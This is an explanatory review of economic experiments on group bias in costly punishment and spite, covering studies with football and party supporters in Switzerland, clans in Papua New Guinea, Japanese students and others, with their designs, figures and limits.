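# Group bias in punishment and destructive conflict between groups: economic experiments with people and with AI agents

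## The games, the groups and what counts as spite

Group bias in punishment is the tendency to punish the same wrong more or less heavily depending on the wrongdoer's group. Economists and psychologists measure it with small decisions about real money. Schiller, Baumgartner and Knoch (2014), in *Intergroup bias in third-party punishment*, gave one such decision to students who followed a football club or a political party. Two strangers have played a game in which each could pass 20 points to the other. One passed and now has none, while the other kept everything and now has 60. An observer, who lost nothing in the game, holds 10 points worth one Swiss franc. For every point the observer gives up, the player who kept everything loses 3, and the observer keeps whatever is left. The observer sees on a screen that the victim belongs to the observer's own club or party, and that the player who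 kept everything belongs to the same one, to its rival, or to neither.

In third-party punishment, someone who was not harmed pays to cut the earnings of a person who wronged someone else. The punishment is parochial if its severity depends on the group membership of the violator, the victim or the punisher. Experimenters have tested three claims: that people punish outsiders (the "outgroup") more than they would punish anyone else for the same act, that they spare insiders (the "ingroup"), and that groups fight one another more wastefully than individuals do. Loyalty, fear and a wish to win can lead to the same payments as dislike of outsiders, so much of the research tries to tell these motives apart. More recently, researchers have run games of this kind with AI agents, programs in which a language model makes the choices.

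### The games and their prices

The two strangers played a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each started with 20 points, and any points one passed to the other were doubled.

| | The other passes | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Player passes** | both get 40 | player 0, other 60 |
| **Player keeps** | player 60, other 0 | both get 20 |

Keeping earns a player 20 points more than passing, whatever the other player does, but two players who both keep get half of what they would get if both passed. Passing is cooperation and keeping is defection, and experimenters usually treat defection against a cooperator as the breach of a norm. In this version it is a little unclear whether a defector has breached a norm, because the players choose at the same moment and a player may keep out of fear that the other will. Schiller and colleagues chose this version partly because bystanders in ordinary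 life often have to judge people whose intentions are unclear.

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum, say 100 points, and decides how much to give to a second player, who has no money and makes no decisions. The first player therefore can't excuse giving little as fear of what the other might do. If chance decided who got the money, an even split is the obvious standard, and an observer with points to spend can punish a dictator who gives less.

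Punishment in these experiments always has a cost to the punisher and a cost to the target, which are 1 and 3 in the opening example. Instructions tend to avoid loaded words. In *Driving Forces Behind Informal Sanctions*, for example, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2005) had participants assign "deduction points". Many experimenters also use the strategy method, which collects decisions in advance. Falk and colleagues showed each player in a three-person game four screens, one for every combination of what the other two might have done, and the player filled in all four before learning what had actually happened. This method yields far more data, including on acts that few people commit, but participants may decide less emotionally than they would after seeing what others actually did.

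A player who cares only about their own earnings never pays for any of this in a one-off game. An observer who spends *p* of 10 points keeps 10 − *p* whatever the others did, so spending nothing earns the most. Self-interested people therefore carry out no costly punishment in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. Still, cheating a cooperator gains a player 20 points, and seven deduction points would take away 21, so a threat of seven would deter a player who believed it. But a selfish observer would not carry out the threat once the cheating had happened, and in the Swiss experiment the games were over before any observer saw them.

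Unprovoked harm makes even less sense for such a player. In the game at the centre of *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, two people each draw a benefit from ordinary dealings, and each can pay a cost to wipe out the other's benefit. Paying leaves a player worse off whatever the other does, which is what game theorists mean when they say that a choice is strictly dominated. The game goes by the name of Prisoner's Delight, since selfishness here leads people to leave each other alone. (Contests, in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of a prize and never get the spending back, are different, because there a selfish player does spend something.)

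Spending points to punish or harm someone therefore suggests a motive other than earnings, provided the person understood the rules and did not expect to meet the target again. The second condition may be hard to meet. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, discuss the possibility that people bring into the laboratory habits that evolved where encounters were seldom anonymous or final. If so, someone may punish a stranger as though they would meet again.

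### Groups made and groups found

Experimenters either create groups or use existing ones. They can create groups by giving strangers arbitrary labels, such as red team and blue team, when the strangers share no history or interest. Psychologists call these minimal groups. Because chance decides who joins which group, any difference in behaviour must come from the label. Existing groups include villages, political parties, football supporters and army platoons. Schiller and colleagues emailed students about their interests and recruited those who rated their interest in football or politics at least 3 on a five-point scale.

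Found groups are closer than minimal groups to the conflicts people worry about, but their effects are harder to interpret. A supporter of one party may expect supporters of the other to cheat more, may hold a grievance against them, or may know fewer of them. Villagers may meet again after the experiment, so a deduction could have a real deterrent effect. The experimenter cannot separate these factors from group membership itself. Platoons can fall somewhere in between. If an army fills them at random, the members have real ties but did not choose one another. The drawback of minimal groups is that a pattern among people with arbitrary labels may be weaker than, or different from, the pattern among people with a history.

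### Spite and the motives that resemble it

Spite means accepting a loss to make someone else worse off, as an end in itself. *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game* (Watson, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes spite from punishment by motive. A punisher harms someone to change what that person does later, whereas a spiteful person's aim is the harm itself and any benefit is secondary. Spite is therefore hard to detect, because experimenters see only the payments and have to infer the motives. They can, however, change the payoffs and see who stops paying to harm others.

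Suppose two strangers hold 10 points each, neither has done anything to the other, and only one of them can act. That player gives up 1 point to destroy 1 of the other's, which leaves both with 9. Spite is about the only motive that could explain this, because the player lost money, did not get ahead of the other, and had no wrong to put right.

If two players start with 10 points each and one pays 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's, the payer ends with 9 and the other with 7. A player who only wants to get ahead would pay at this price but not at 1 for 1, which leaves the gap between them unchanged. Falk and colleagues designed their experiment around this difference. In one treatment, each token a player spent cost the target one token. In the other, it cost a defector 2.5 tokens and a cooperator 3⅓. Raihani and Bshary think this kind of competition explains much of what researchers have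 interpreted as enforcing cooperation. They point out that punishment in these games usually costs the punisher less than the target, which gives players a way to get ahead.

Retaliation is a response to an earlier injury. Suppose one player has paid 1 point to destroy 3 of the other's, leaving the attacker with 9 and the victim with 7. If the victim pays 1 to destroy 3 in return, both finish with 6, but someone who only disliked being behind would do the same. If the victim can only pay 1 to destroy 1, the attacker finishes with 8 and the victim with 6, so the gap doesn't narrow. A victim who still pays, but would have left an innocent player alone, is retaliating.

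In norm enforcement, the person who pays to punish is never the victim. In the opening example, an observer who spends 5 points reduces the cheat's total from 60 to 45 and gains nothing. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism* uses the term "altruistic punishment" for paying, with no prospect of repayment, to punish people who break norms of cooperation. Someone who cares only about the rule should spend the same 5 points whichever club the cheat supports.

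Parochial altruism is a personal sacrifice that helps one's own group and harms another. Suppose a player can pay 1 point to give each of three teammates 2 points and take 2 from each of three rivals. Loyalty and hostility would explain the payment equally well. Adding an option at the same price that gives the teammates their 2 points and leaves the rivals alone helps distinguish the two motives, because a player who is only loyal has no reason to prefer the harmful version.

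The pair that gives experimenters most trouble is spite and retaliation for something that has not happened yet. There is a neat formal treatment in *An experimental investigation on the dark side of emotions and its aftereffects*, for a game in which two players decide simultaneously whether to destroy part of each other's money. Leaving out the player's own expected loss, which is the same whichever way the player chooses, a player destroys when

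*S* + *R*α > *c*

where *c* is the cost of destroying, *S* the satisfaction of destroying as such, α the probability the player gives to the partner's destroying too, and *R* the strength of the wish to punish a partner who does. If *S* is larger than *c*, the player destroys the money of a partner whom they know to be harmless. If *S* is zero, the player does so only when α is above *c*/*R*. With a cost of 1 and an *R* of 4, a suspicion of a little over one in four is enough. Two people with no spite in them at all can ruin each other this way.

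Papers define spite differently, which matters when comparing them. Falk and colleagues count wanting to widen the payoff gap as one form of spitefulness. Biologists use a stricter definition. In *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) define spite as harming one's own fitness to harm another's, and they class harm that brings the actor a direct benefit as selfish. In fights between groups, getting ahead is often the whole purpose, so it is more useful to distinguish the wish to win from spite.

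### A neutral cheat and a blameless target

Suppose observers spend an average of 4 points to punish a cheat from the rival club and 2 to punish a cheat from their own. (The figures are invented.) We can't tell from these figures whether the observers are harsher on rivals, more lenient with their own club, or both. That depends on what they would spend to punish a cheat who supports neither club. If they would spend 4, the whole difference is ingroup leniency, which means punishing an insider less than an unaffiliated person who did the same. If they would spend 2, the whole difference is outgroup discrimination, which means punishing an outsider more than an unaffiliated person who did the same. If they would spend 3, each accounts for half. Schiller and colleagues raised this problem with earlier experiments on costly third-party punishment, which had no unaffiliated cheat for comparison,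 and included one in their own experiment for that reason.

The victim's group also has to stay the same. An observer may punish a rival harshly out of sympathy for a fellow supporter whom the rival cheated. In the Swiss experiment, the victim always came from the observer's own group, so this sympathy could arise equally whether the cheater was a rival or a fellow supporter.

A neutral baseline has its own weaknesses. Participants who see only a question mark may imagine a rival or a friend. Schiller and colleagues told participants that unaffiliated players belonged to neither group, and suggested that later studies check how people actually picture them. Another difficulty, raised in *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, is that a study cannot detect leniency towards insiders if hardly anyone punishes the neutral person. The same paper lists reasons other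 than hostility for punishing outsiders more than neutral people: the same act may look like a worse breach when an outsider commits it, empathy may restrain the punisher less, or the punisher may expect fewer future dealings with the outsider. Fear is another possible reason. *The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* proposes that an observer who sees an outsider harm an insider thinks "I could be next" and punishes to prevent it.

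Punishment is better evidence of hostility when the target did nothing wrong. The Swiss experiment included such targets, because in some rounds both players had passed their points and the observer could still deduct points. Schiller and colleagues regard any points spent on a cooperative outsider as aimed solely at harming the outgroup. That is slightly too strong, because the cooperator has 40 points and the observer has 10, so envy or status-seeking could also play a part. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* lists both among the motives for destruction. But cooperators from every group hold the same 40 points, so envy of the money cannot by itself explain why an observer would single out the rival's supporters. The blameless target is therefore most useful when the experiment also includes a neutral target.

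Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, removed the wrongdoing altogether, in an experiment without groups. Pairs of students earned money by rating magazine advertisements, and after each round each student could destroy up to 80 cents of the other's earnings. Destroying money brought no gain, and the two students had equal expected earnings. It was also free, so strictly it was not spite, and the same two people met in every round, so grievances could build up. Abbink and Herrmann (2009), in *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, cut the game to a single round, gave both players the same sum and charged them for destruction. The players still chose simultaneously, so a player could destroy the other's money because they expected the other to do the same, which Abbink and Sadrieh call pre-emptive retaliation.

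Watson and colleagues closed that gap by telling each participant that the other person would have no chance to respond. They also objected to letting people choose only between harm and doing nothing, because a participant may choose harm for its novelty or for lack of anything else to do. Their participants could move a slider either way, spending up to 10 points to raise or lower the other person's score by up to 30. Because the other person could lose more points than the participant spent, someone who lowered the score might only have wanted to finish ahead.

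## Punishing on behalf of one's own: villagers in Papua New Guinea and rival supporters in Switzerland

In 2006 the economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr published an experiment with two clans in Papua New Guinea, the Wolimbka and the Ngenika. The clans were distinct but not hostile, according to *Beware of the Others?*, an online account of the study. Villagers played a dictator game with an observer. The dictator held 10 kina, a good day's wages there, and chose how much to give to a recipient who had nothing. The observer held 5 kina and could spend 0, 1 or 2 of them to punish the dictator, who lost 3 kina for each one spent. Players learned which clan the other two came from, but never who they were.

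Many of the villagers had little or no schooling, so Bernhard explained the game in Pidgin with coins and cups, and only people who could work out the payoffs in test questions played. Each observer made eleven decisions, one for every whole number of kina the dictator might have given, before learning the actual amount.

Observers could spend at most 2 kina on punishment, which was just enough to deter a selfish dictator. A dictator who kept all 10 kina and received the maximum punishment ended up with 4, 1 less than a dictator who gave half away and was not punished. If the observer spent only 1 kina, a dictator who kept everything still ended up with 7. A selfish dictator therefore had reason to share only if they expected close to the maximum punishment.

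### Whose victim it was

From the observer's point of view, two clans and three players form four combinations. The last column ranks the combinations by the punishment of stingy dictators, as reported in *Beware of the Others?*.

| Dictator | Recipient | Punishment of low gifts |
|---|---|---|
| other clan | observer's clan | strongest |
| observer's clan | observer's clan | strong |
| observer's clan | other clan | weak |
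| other clan | other clan | weak |

In every row, observers spent more on punishment the less the dictator had given. They also spent much more when the recipient belonged to their own clan, whichever clan the dictator came from. When the recipient was from their own clan, observers punished a dictator from their own clan less than one from the other clan.

Observers punished outsiders for what they had done to a member of the observers' own clan, and this larger effect is easy to miss in summaries of the experiment. *Preferences and beliefs in ingroup favoritism*, for example, correctly cites the experiment as early evidence that people punish their own group less, but omits this effect. Hostility towards the other clan doesn't easily explain the bottom row of the table. Observers who wanted an excuse to hurt its members could have punished a greedy outsider who had cheated another outsider,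 but they mostly left that dictator alone.

The dictators seem to have anticipated this bias. After choosing, each one estimated how much most observers would punish gifts of 0, 5 and 10 kina. Dictators expected leniency from an observer of their own clan, and they broke the sharing norm more often when they had one. The bias therefore cost recipients money, because some dictators gave less when they expected lighter punishment.

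Bernhard and her colleagues also estimated how much the dictators would have given if they had expected no punishment, by fitting a line relating gifts to expected punishment and extending it to zero punishment. By this estimate, 57% of the average gift was voluntary when the recipient came from the dictator's own clan, but only 20% when the recipient came from the other clan. Most of the giving between clans seems to have depended on the threat of punishment. The exact percentages may be inaccurate, because a dictator who had just given away half the money might overstate the threat to explain the gift.

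The villagers punished hardest when an outsider cheated a member of their own clan. This is the opposite of what we would expect if sharing norms existed to keep cooperation going inside a group. An outsider who gave nothing to a clan member would then have broken no rule that applies to outsiders, and observers should save their money for punishing cheats within the clan. *Beware of the Others?* passes on an explanation based on reputation, that a clan that reliably hits back for its members makes all of them safer. Punishment in the experiment could have carried that message, because about ten days after the Ngenika played, the experimenters came back, told each of them what the Wolimbka players had decided, and paid them accordingly.

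*The Influence of Social Relationships on Third-Party Punishment* proposes personal fear as a motive, which would also produce some of this pattern. An insider who short-changes an outsider is little threat to another insider, which fits the weak punishment in the third row. The fourth row fits less well, because a worried observer might expect someone who cheats their own clan to cheat strangers too, and should therefore punish them, yet few observers punished much. Perhaps they regarded it as the other clan's business.

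### Helping the victim instead

Punishing the dictator did not change how much the recipient received. An observer who cared only about a cheated clan member would presumably have preferred to give that person money, but the game did not allow it. *Intergroup bias influences third-party punishment and compensation* reports an experiment that did. The 163 participants watched a dictator game and then chose whether to punish the dictator or compensate the recipient, either of whom could be an insider or an outsider.

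Participants often declined to punish insider dictators, and they often compensated victims from both groups. When both players were outsiders, participants often did nothing, as in Papua New Guinea. They punished outsider dictators more harshly than others overall. When an outsider had cheated an insider, they punished about as often as they compensated, so sympathy for the victim explains some of their response but probably not all of it. The punishment could still be deterrence rather than malice, because a fine might prevent the next case, while compensation only repairs the damage already done.

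In *Group Membership Modulates the Neural Circuitry Underlying Third Party Punishment*, Morese, Rabellino and colleagues (2016) found that people also acted to protect their compatriots when they played with members of their own and another national group.

### Two thirds and one third

Bernhard and colleagues had no neutral dictator, so their results cannot show how much of the gap between the top two rows is outgroup discrimination and how much is ingroup leniency. The Swiss experiment by Schiller and colleagues can separate the two. Its 89 observers (39 recruited through football, 50 through politics) judged players who had cheated one of the observer's fellow supporters. Schiller and colleagues made the victims insiders because earlier work had found hardly any costly punishment on behalf of outsiders.

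The table shows the average number of points, out of 10, that observers spent to reduce each player's income. The other player had passed their points in every case.

| Player who could lose points | After keeping their points | After passing their points |
|---|---|---|
| Supporter of the rival | 3.85 | 0.93 |
| Unaffiliated | 2.61 | 0.19 |
| Supporter of the observer's own side | 1.99 | 0.11 |

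Observers spent 1.86 points more on punishing a rival who cheated than on punishing a cheat from their own side. Two thirds of that gap (1.24 points) was outgroup discrimination, meaning harsher treatment of rivals than of a neutral person (3.85 versus 2.61). The other third (0.62 points) was ingroup leniency, meaning milder treatment of insiders than of a neutral person (1.99 versus 2.61). The bias did not differ reliably between football supporters and party supporters, or between men and women.

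The two-to-one ratio is imprecise. Based on the reported standard error and significance level, the 95% interval is about 0.7 to 1.8 points for outgroup discrimination and just above zero to about 1.2 for leniency, so the two overlap considerably. There is reasonable evidence that both effects exist, although leniency is only just significant at the usual threshold (*p* = 0.033). Another sample of 89 could easily give a different ratio or change which effect is larger.

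Observers gave up nearly 40% of their endowment to punish a rival who had cheated, and the rival lost about 11.6 points out of 60. But cheating had earned that rival an extra 20 points, so even the cheats whom observers punished hardest came out ahead.

### Paying to hurt a rival who did nothing wrong

The right-hand column of the table is the experiment's closest measure of spite. Observers spent an average of 0.93 points to take money away from a rival who had broken no norm and had just given 40 points to one of the observer's fellow supporters. They spent almost nothing on punishing cooperators who were unaffiliated or on their own side.

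Schiller and colleagues stress that 0.93 is small compared with the 3.85 points observers spent on rivals who cheated. The same numbers could also mean that much of the "punishment bias" against rivals is a standing willingness to take money from them, which increases when they cheat. Observers spent 1.24 points more on a cheating rival than on a cheating neutral person, and 0.74 points more on a blameless rival than on a blameless neutral person. The extra harshness toward blameless rivals was therefore about 60% as large as the extra harshness toward cheating rivals. The difference between the two, which would be the part that cheating provokes, narrowly misses significance (*p* = 0.052).

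Probably only a minority of observers were willing to spend points on punishing a cooperative rival. Observers spent an average of 0.93 points on this, and the reported standard error implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, as one would expect if most spent nothing and a few spent a lot. Sixteen of the 89 observers never spent a point on punishing anyone.

In Papua New Guinea, by contrast, even outsiders who cheated other outsiders were punished lightly. The choice of groups may explain the difference, since Schiller and colleagues chose rivals, whereas the two clans were not enemies. Schiller and colleagues also note that several earlier experiments with a neutral comparison, which asked people to share out money and did not use rival groups, had traced group bias mainly to favouring insiders. They suggest that rivalry and norm-breaking bring out discrimination against outsiders,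 but their experiment could not test this because it had no non-rival groups and no sharing task.

### What the observers said they wanted

After the game, observers saw the cheating cases again and rated, from 1 to 7, how much three motives had influenced them: getting back at the cheat, the satisfaction they expected from punishing, and improving the cheat's future behaviour. Schiller and colleagues then checked whether people whose motives differed more between groups also punished more unequally.

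The wish for retribution was related to both kinds of bias. Observers who felt it more strongly towards rivals than towards neutral cheats also fined rivals more, and those who felt it less towards their own side fined their own side less. Expected satisfaction from punishing was correlated with harsher fines for rivals (0.28) but not with leniency towards one's own side (0.01). The wish to improve the cheat's behaviour was correlated with leniency (0.30) but not with harsher fines for rivals (0.01).

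This evidence is fairly weak. Observers rated their motives after they had acted, so someone who had just spent 5 points punishing a rival may well have inferred from that choice that they wanted revenge. The ratings also explain only about 15% of the variation in discrimination and 19% of the variation in leniency.

Brain scans offer some independent support. Thomas Baumgartner, a member of the Swiss team, had published a study of such observers with other colleagues in 2012. *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness* describes an experiment of this design, in which harsher punishment of outsiders went with more activity in the right dorsal caudate, part of the brain's reward circuit, and in the right lateral prefrontal cortex. Researchers had already linked both regions to punishment by victims themselves. Lighter punishment of insiders went with activity in a separate network, which, to judge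 by the title of Baumgartner's paper, is the one people use to think about what others are thinking. The scans do not establish that observers enjoyed punishing outsiders or looked for excuses for insiders. The caudate, for one, is active in many situations besides enjoyment.

In that account's behavioural comparison, observers punished outsiders who had cheated an insider much more than they punished insiders who had cheated an outsider. These cases differ in both the violator's group and the victim's group, and the villagers' choices suggest that the victim's group alone could produce a large gap.

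### Doubt, deception and the neutral person

In the Swiss experiment, nobody could be sure why a player had kept the points. Schiller and colleagues think that observers gave the benefit of the doubt to members of their own group but not to rivals. If so, the leniency they measured depends on this uncertainty, and it might shrink or even reverse when guilt is clear, as it has in some other experiments.

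The experiment also used what Schiller and colleagues call a mild form of deception. Observers believed that their points would cut the income of a particular player. In fact, about 15 observers judged each player, and the player lost the average of the deductions they chose. An observer who spent 5 points thought they were taking 15 from a rival but really took about 1. Observers didn't know this, so it shouldn't have changed their choices.

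Another problem is that observers could only take money away, which may have led them to assume that the experimenter wanted them to do so. Schiller and colleagues doubt that participants would give up so much money merely to please an experimenter, but they concede that they can't rule it out, and they recommend letting observers reward players as well. Such an assumption could explain part of the 2.61 points that observers spent on punishing neutral cheats, but not why they punished rivals more heavily.

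The neutral baseline also has a problem. *Social Identity and Punishment* (Butler, Conzo and Leroch, 2014) compared 100 students in Rome, divided into two arbitrary groups, with 96 students who heard nothing about groups. Observers put a value on a small, fixed punishment for someone who had treated another person unfairly. Those in the sessions with groups valued it more if it fell on an outsider. Those in the sessions without groups valued it about as much as the grouped observers valued punishing an insider.

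Those results suggest that people treat a stranger as one of their own when nobody has been divided into groups. Measured against that baseline, the bias consists entirely of extra harshness towards outsiders, with no leniency towards insiders. In the Swiss experiment, treatment of the neutral person fell between that of a friend and that of a rival. But Swiss observers saw the unaffiliated player, shown as a question mark, in the same series of rounds as rival shirts and party symbols, and knew that this person had not joined their side. The students in Rome had no groups to consider. How much of a bias counts as leniency therefore depends partly on whether the neutral person is outside both groups or in a setting without groups.

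### Victims who punish for themselves

Victims have a grievance that observers lack, and it might matter more to them than group membership. *The impact of group membership on punishment versus partner rejection*, a paper by Loustau and colleagues, tests this with online games in which another player splits a dollar with the participant by choosing between two lotteries. One lottery gives the other player the whole dollar two times in three and an even split otherwise, and the second reverses the odds. A selfish choice can therefore lead to a fair split by luck, and a fair choice to an unfair one.

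In the first experiment, participants joined Team Cat or Team Owl based on the first word they spotted in a small puzzle. Those in the punishment version could then add or remove up to 30 cents of the other player's money for free. On average, they removed 1 cent from members of their own team and 3 cents from members of the other team. This difference is statistically reliable but very small. An unequal outcome changed the average adjustment by about 15 cents, and a selfish choice changed it by 8 or 9.

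The second experiment sorted people by their position on abortion and included players with no strong view. Participants could now remove 30 cents or do nothing. They removed it from 42% of opponents, 33% of neutral players and 29% of people on their own side. Of the 13-point gap between opponents and insiders, 9 points are outgroup discrimination and 4 are leniency, again a split of about two thirds to one third. The match with the Swiss figures may be luck, since those figures are uncertain. Loustau and colleagues describe the 4-point difference as not significant and conclude that outgroup derogation drives most of the bias. However, their regression table, which pools punishment with the other response they studied, shows a significant difference between neutral players and insiders (*p* = 0.011).

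That other response was to ask for a new partner, which was open to some participants who could not touch the money. Group membership hardly mattered here, as they rejected 47% of opponents, 45% of neutral players and 44% of their own side. This is a little odd if dislike is behind the punishment, because people usually avoid those they dislike. But the new partner always came from the same group as the old one, so participants could not avoid the other side by leaving.

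Removing the money cost participants nothing, so these experiments can't show spite in the strict sense. Loustau and colleagues expect the same results with costly punishment, based on other research. They also wanted to clarify the mixed results of earlier experiments on punishment by victims, some of which found harsher punishment of outsiders, some harsher punishment of insiders, and some no clear difference.

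### Children, teenagers and the reviews

The bias appears early. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Group membership and adolescents' third-party punishment*, cite Jordan, McAuliffe and Warneken's 2014 study of children as evidence that observers punish violators from their own group less. In their own experiment, Zhang and Li's team gave 306 Chinese pupils aged 12 to 15 a story in which two singers win 100 yuan and one of them collects the prize and keeps 80. The pupils imagined that this singer was either a classmate or from another class, while the partner was always a stranger. They said how many units of punishment they would impose, from 0 to 4.

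Pupils punished a classmate less than a stranger. Girls' punishments averaged 2.08 units for a classmate and 2.51 for a stranger, and the difference was larger among boys. Boys also rated the same 80:20 split as less unfair when a classmate had made it, and it made them less angry. Girls' ratings of unfairness and anger hardly changed, even though they punished the classmate less. It looks as if group membership can change how bad an act seems, and can also reduce the punishment for an act that seems just as bad. The punishment was hypothetical, so pupils gave up nothing to punish. Zhang and colleagues also assigned whole classes to one version or the other, four to each, but analysed the pupils as if they were independent, so differences between the eight classes could account for some of the effect.

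Zhang and colleagues cite a 2016 review by McAuliffe and Dunham and a 2021 meta-analysis by Lazić and colleagues, which found that children, adolescents and adults are more likely to punish outsiders than insiders for an offence. *The Development of Intergroup Cooperation* summarises the research on adults in the same way and adds that they punish more harshly when an inequality hurts someone in their own group.

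Results differ between experiments, and Zhang and colleagues think the price of punishment may be one reason. They suggest that people who pay to punish do so to keep their own group in order, and therefore punish insiders more harshly, while people who can punish for free favour their own group. The experiments in Papua New Guinea and Switzerland fit this idea poorly, because observers in both paid for every deduction and were still more lenient towards their own side.

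## When insiders are punished more: the "false friends" experiment

When someone pays to punish a cheat, everyone who deals with that cheat later benefits from the better behaviour without paying for it, so punishing is itself a kind of cooperation. People usually cooperate more with their own group, which suggests that they should also spend more on punishing cheats within it. Shinada, Yamagishi and Ohmura tested this prediction in *False friends are worse than bitter enemies* (2004). They expected it to hold only for people who cooperate themselves.

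Ninety students at Hokkaido University took part, each alone at a computer. Each believed that seven others were playing, three from the student's own school of the university and four from another. The seven did not exist. When few students had turned up, an experimenter went into the empty rooms nearby and read the instructions loudly.

In each round, three members of each group received 200 yen, about two dollars, and the fourth observed. The three could give money to one another in a circle, so nobody could repay the person who had given to them, and the experimenters doubled every gift. Each finished with 400 yen if all three gave everything, and with 200 if nobody gave.

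Each student played two rounds as a giver, and both times the computer reported that a groupmate had given the full 200 yen. Shinada and colleagues classified the students by their second-round choices, because by then those who held money back were less likely to be doing so out of fear. Of the 87 students analysed, they counted the 45 who gave everything as cooperators. They called the other 42 non-cooperators, which is a harsh label because these students gave 90 yen on average.

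In the third round the student became the observer and saw what all six givers had done. In one group they had given 50, 180 and 200 yen, and in the other 120, 160 and 200. Some students saw the 50-yen cheat in their own school's group, and others saw it in the other school's. They could spend up to 200 yen to fine each giver, who lost three times the amount spent. The students knew that this was the last round, so a fine could not improve anyone's later behaviour.

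Fifty-three of the 87 paid to punish someone. On average, students spent 34 yen punishing the cheat, enough to take away 103 of the 150 yen that the cheat had kept. The table shows how much of their punishment spending went on the cheat.

| | Cheat from own school | Cheat from other school |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperators** | 50.1% | 25.0% |
| **Non-cooperators** | 22.0% | 45.1% |

Cooperators punished the cheat more when the cheat was an insider, while non-cooperators did so when the cheat was an outsider. Both differences are barely statistically significant, and nobody had predicted the one among non-cooperators. If roughly equal numbers of students saw each version, a little over a third of the punishment spending was aimed at the cheat in both, so the students as a whole showed almost no bias.

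The percentages are also a poor measure of severity. A student who spent 10 yen, all of it on the cheat, counts the same as one who spent 200 yen the same way, and a student who spent nothing counts as zero.

A bigger problem is that gifts stayed inside each group, so an insider who cheated always cheated another insider, and an outsider cheated another outsider. In these two cases the villagers in Papua New Guinea also punished the insider more, so the Hokkaido cooperators don't contradict them, and only the non-cooperators behaved differently.

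### Getting ahead of the other school

Shinada and colleagues think the two halves of the table reflect different motives. After the game, students rated their anger at people who gave little, how unfair they found them, and how sorry they would have felt for the victims if they had not punished. When the cheat was an insider, students with stronger feelings tended to spend a larger share on punishment, with correlations of 0.26 for anger, 0.33 for unfairness and 0.35 for feeling sorry. When the cheat was an outsider, the correlations were 0.07, −0.12 and 0.14. Each figure comes from only about forty students, and the weak correlations for outsiders don't show what did motivate students to punish them.

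Shinada and colleagues propose that people who punished outsiders wanted to come out ahead of them, which is possible only when a fine costs the target more than the punisher. They mention an unpublished replication in which each unit spent on punishment took only one unit from the target. Punishment of outsiders fell sharply, while punishment of insiders hardly changed. Later, in *Why do third party punish?*, Shinada (2009) reported an experiment in which punishing brought no relative advantage, and both cooperators and non-cooperators now paid more to punish insiders than outsiders.

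If this is right, some of the extra harshness towards rivals in the Swiss experiment, where it also cost one unit to take away three, may have come from a wish to see them finish lower. That wish explains less about Papua New Guinea, where punishment had the same price but observers mostly ignored cheating between outsiders.

Shinada and colleagues speculate that an insider who loses money can see the loss as a demand to cooperate, and may comply. They think an outsider is more likely to see it as an attack, because the outsider's cooperation would not benefit the punisher's group. Their experiment could not test this because the people losing the money were invented.

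### The black sheep effect

Psychologists had already described the black sheep effect, the tendency to judge or punish an insider more harshly than an outsider for the same act. It goes back to experiments that Marques, Yzerbyt and Leyens published in 1988, which Coull, Yzerbyt and colleagues (2001) describe in *Protecting the Ingroup*. Belgian participants rated a Belgian or a North African whom the experimenters had presented as likeable, neutral or unlikeable. They rated the unlikeable Belgian below the unlikeable North African, and the likeable Belgian above the likeable North African. A follow-up found the effect only for qualities that people saw as part of what defined their group.

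These participants gave ratings, which cost them nothing and took nothing from the person they rated. A rating can also be relative to what the rater expects. "Bad" may mean "bad for one of us", and someone who thinks this of a fellow Belgian may still prefer to fine the foreigner. Someone with a low opinion of the black sheep might also simply avoid them instead of fining them. The effect also includes extra praise for good insiders, which has no counterpart in a game where people can only take money away.

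### Teammates who make mean offers

McLeish and Oxoby (2007), in *Identity, Cooperation, and Punishment*, tested whether people will pay to punish unfair insiders. Teams of five to seven students spent half an hour answering twenty questions together. One team answered questions from the American graduate admissions test, and the other matched animals to their collective nouns, such as geese to "gaggle". Each team then saw the other's questions and score, rated the other team relative to itself on traits such as intelligence and creativity, and learned how the other team had rated it.

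The students next played six rounds, each with a new partner from one team or the other. A proposer divided 24 lab dollars, worth ten cents each, and the responder could reduce the proposer's income by 1.5 lab dollars for every lab dollar spent. Since the responder was always the victim, this design avoids the problem in the Hokkaido experiment.

Responders paid to punish 66% of the time when a teammate offered less than half, and 33% of the time when the offer came from someone on the other team. McLeish and Oxoby's estimates imply that responders spent about 5 lab dollars more to punish a teammate who offered nothing than to punish an outsider who did the same. The estimated gap narrowed as offers rose and vanished at an offer of about 9.

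In a smaller version with 37 students, the teams never rated each other, and responders punished unfair offers from teammates (50%) about as often as those from outsiders (44%). The harsher punishment of insiders therefore seems to have depended on hearing the other team's opinion, although the evidence that the two versions differ is weak (*p* = 0.10).

Zhang and colleagues cite another study of victims, by Mendoza, Lane and Amodio (2014), as evidence that people are harsher on insiders. In the ultimatum game it used, one player proposes a split and the other accepts or rejects it. Rejection leaves both with nothing, so a player who turns down 2 out of 10 gives up 2 to deny the proposer 8. According to Zhang and colleagues, participants judged lower offers less fair, which made them angrier and led them to reject the offers.

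In other ultimatum experiments, however, participants rejected outsiders' offers more often than insiders' offers. *Endogenous testosterone correlates with parochial altruism in relation to costly punishment* reports this result in two studies. Of the 95 participants, 41 rejected unfair offers more often when they came from outsiders, by 32 percentage points on average. *Does Competition Really Bring Out the Worst?* reports the same pattern in a sample of men.

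### Protecting cooperation or protecting the group's name

Shinada and colleagues attribute the severity to a wish to maintain cooperation within the group. Coull and colleagues, following Marques, attribute it to a wish to protect the group's image. Disparaging a bad member lets people tell themselves and others that this person isn't really one of them. Both explanations predict harsher treatment of insiders who cheat, so other cases are needed to tell them apart.

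People may judge an insider more harshly than an outsider for embarrassing the group. Coull and colleagues describe a study in which law students rated two poor speeches, one supposedly by a law student and the other by a student of French, and were harsher on the law student. A poor speech takes nothing from other law students, so the harsher rating looks like concern for the group's image.

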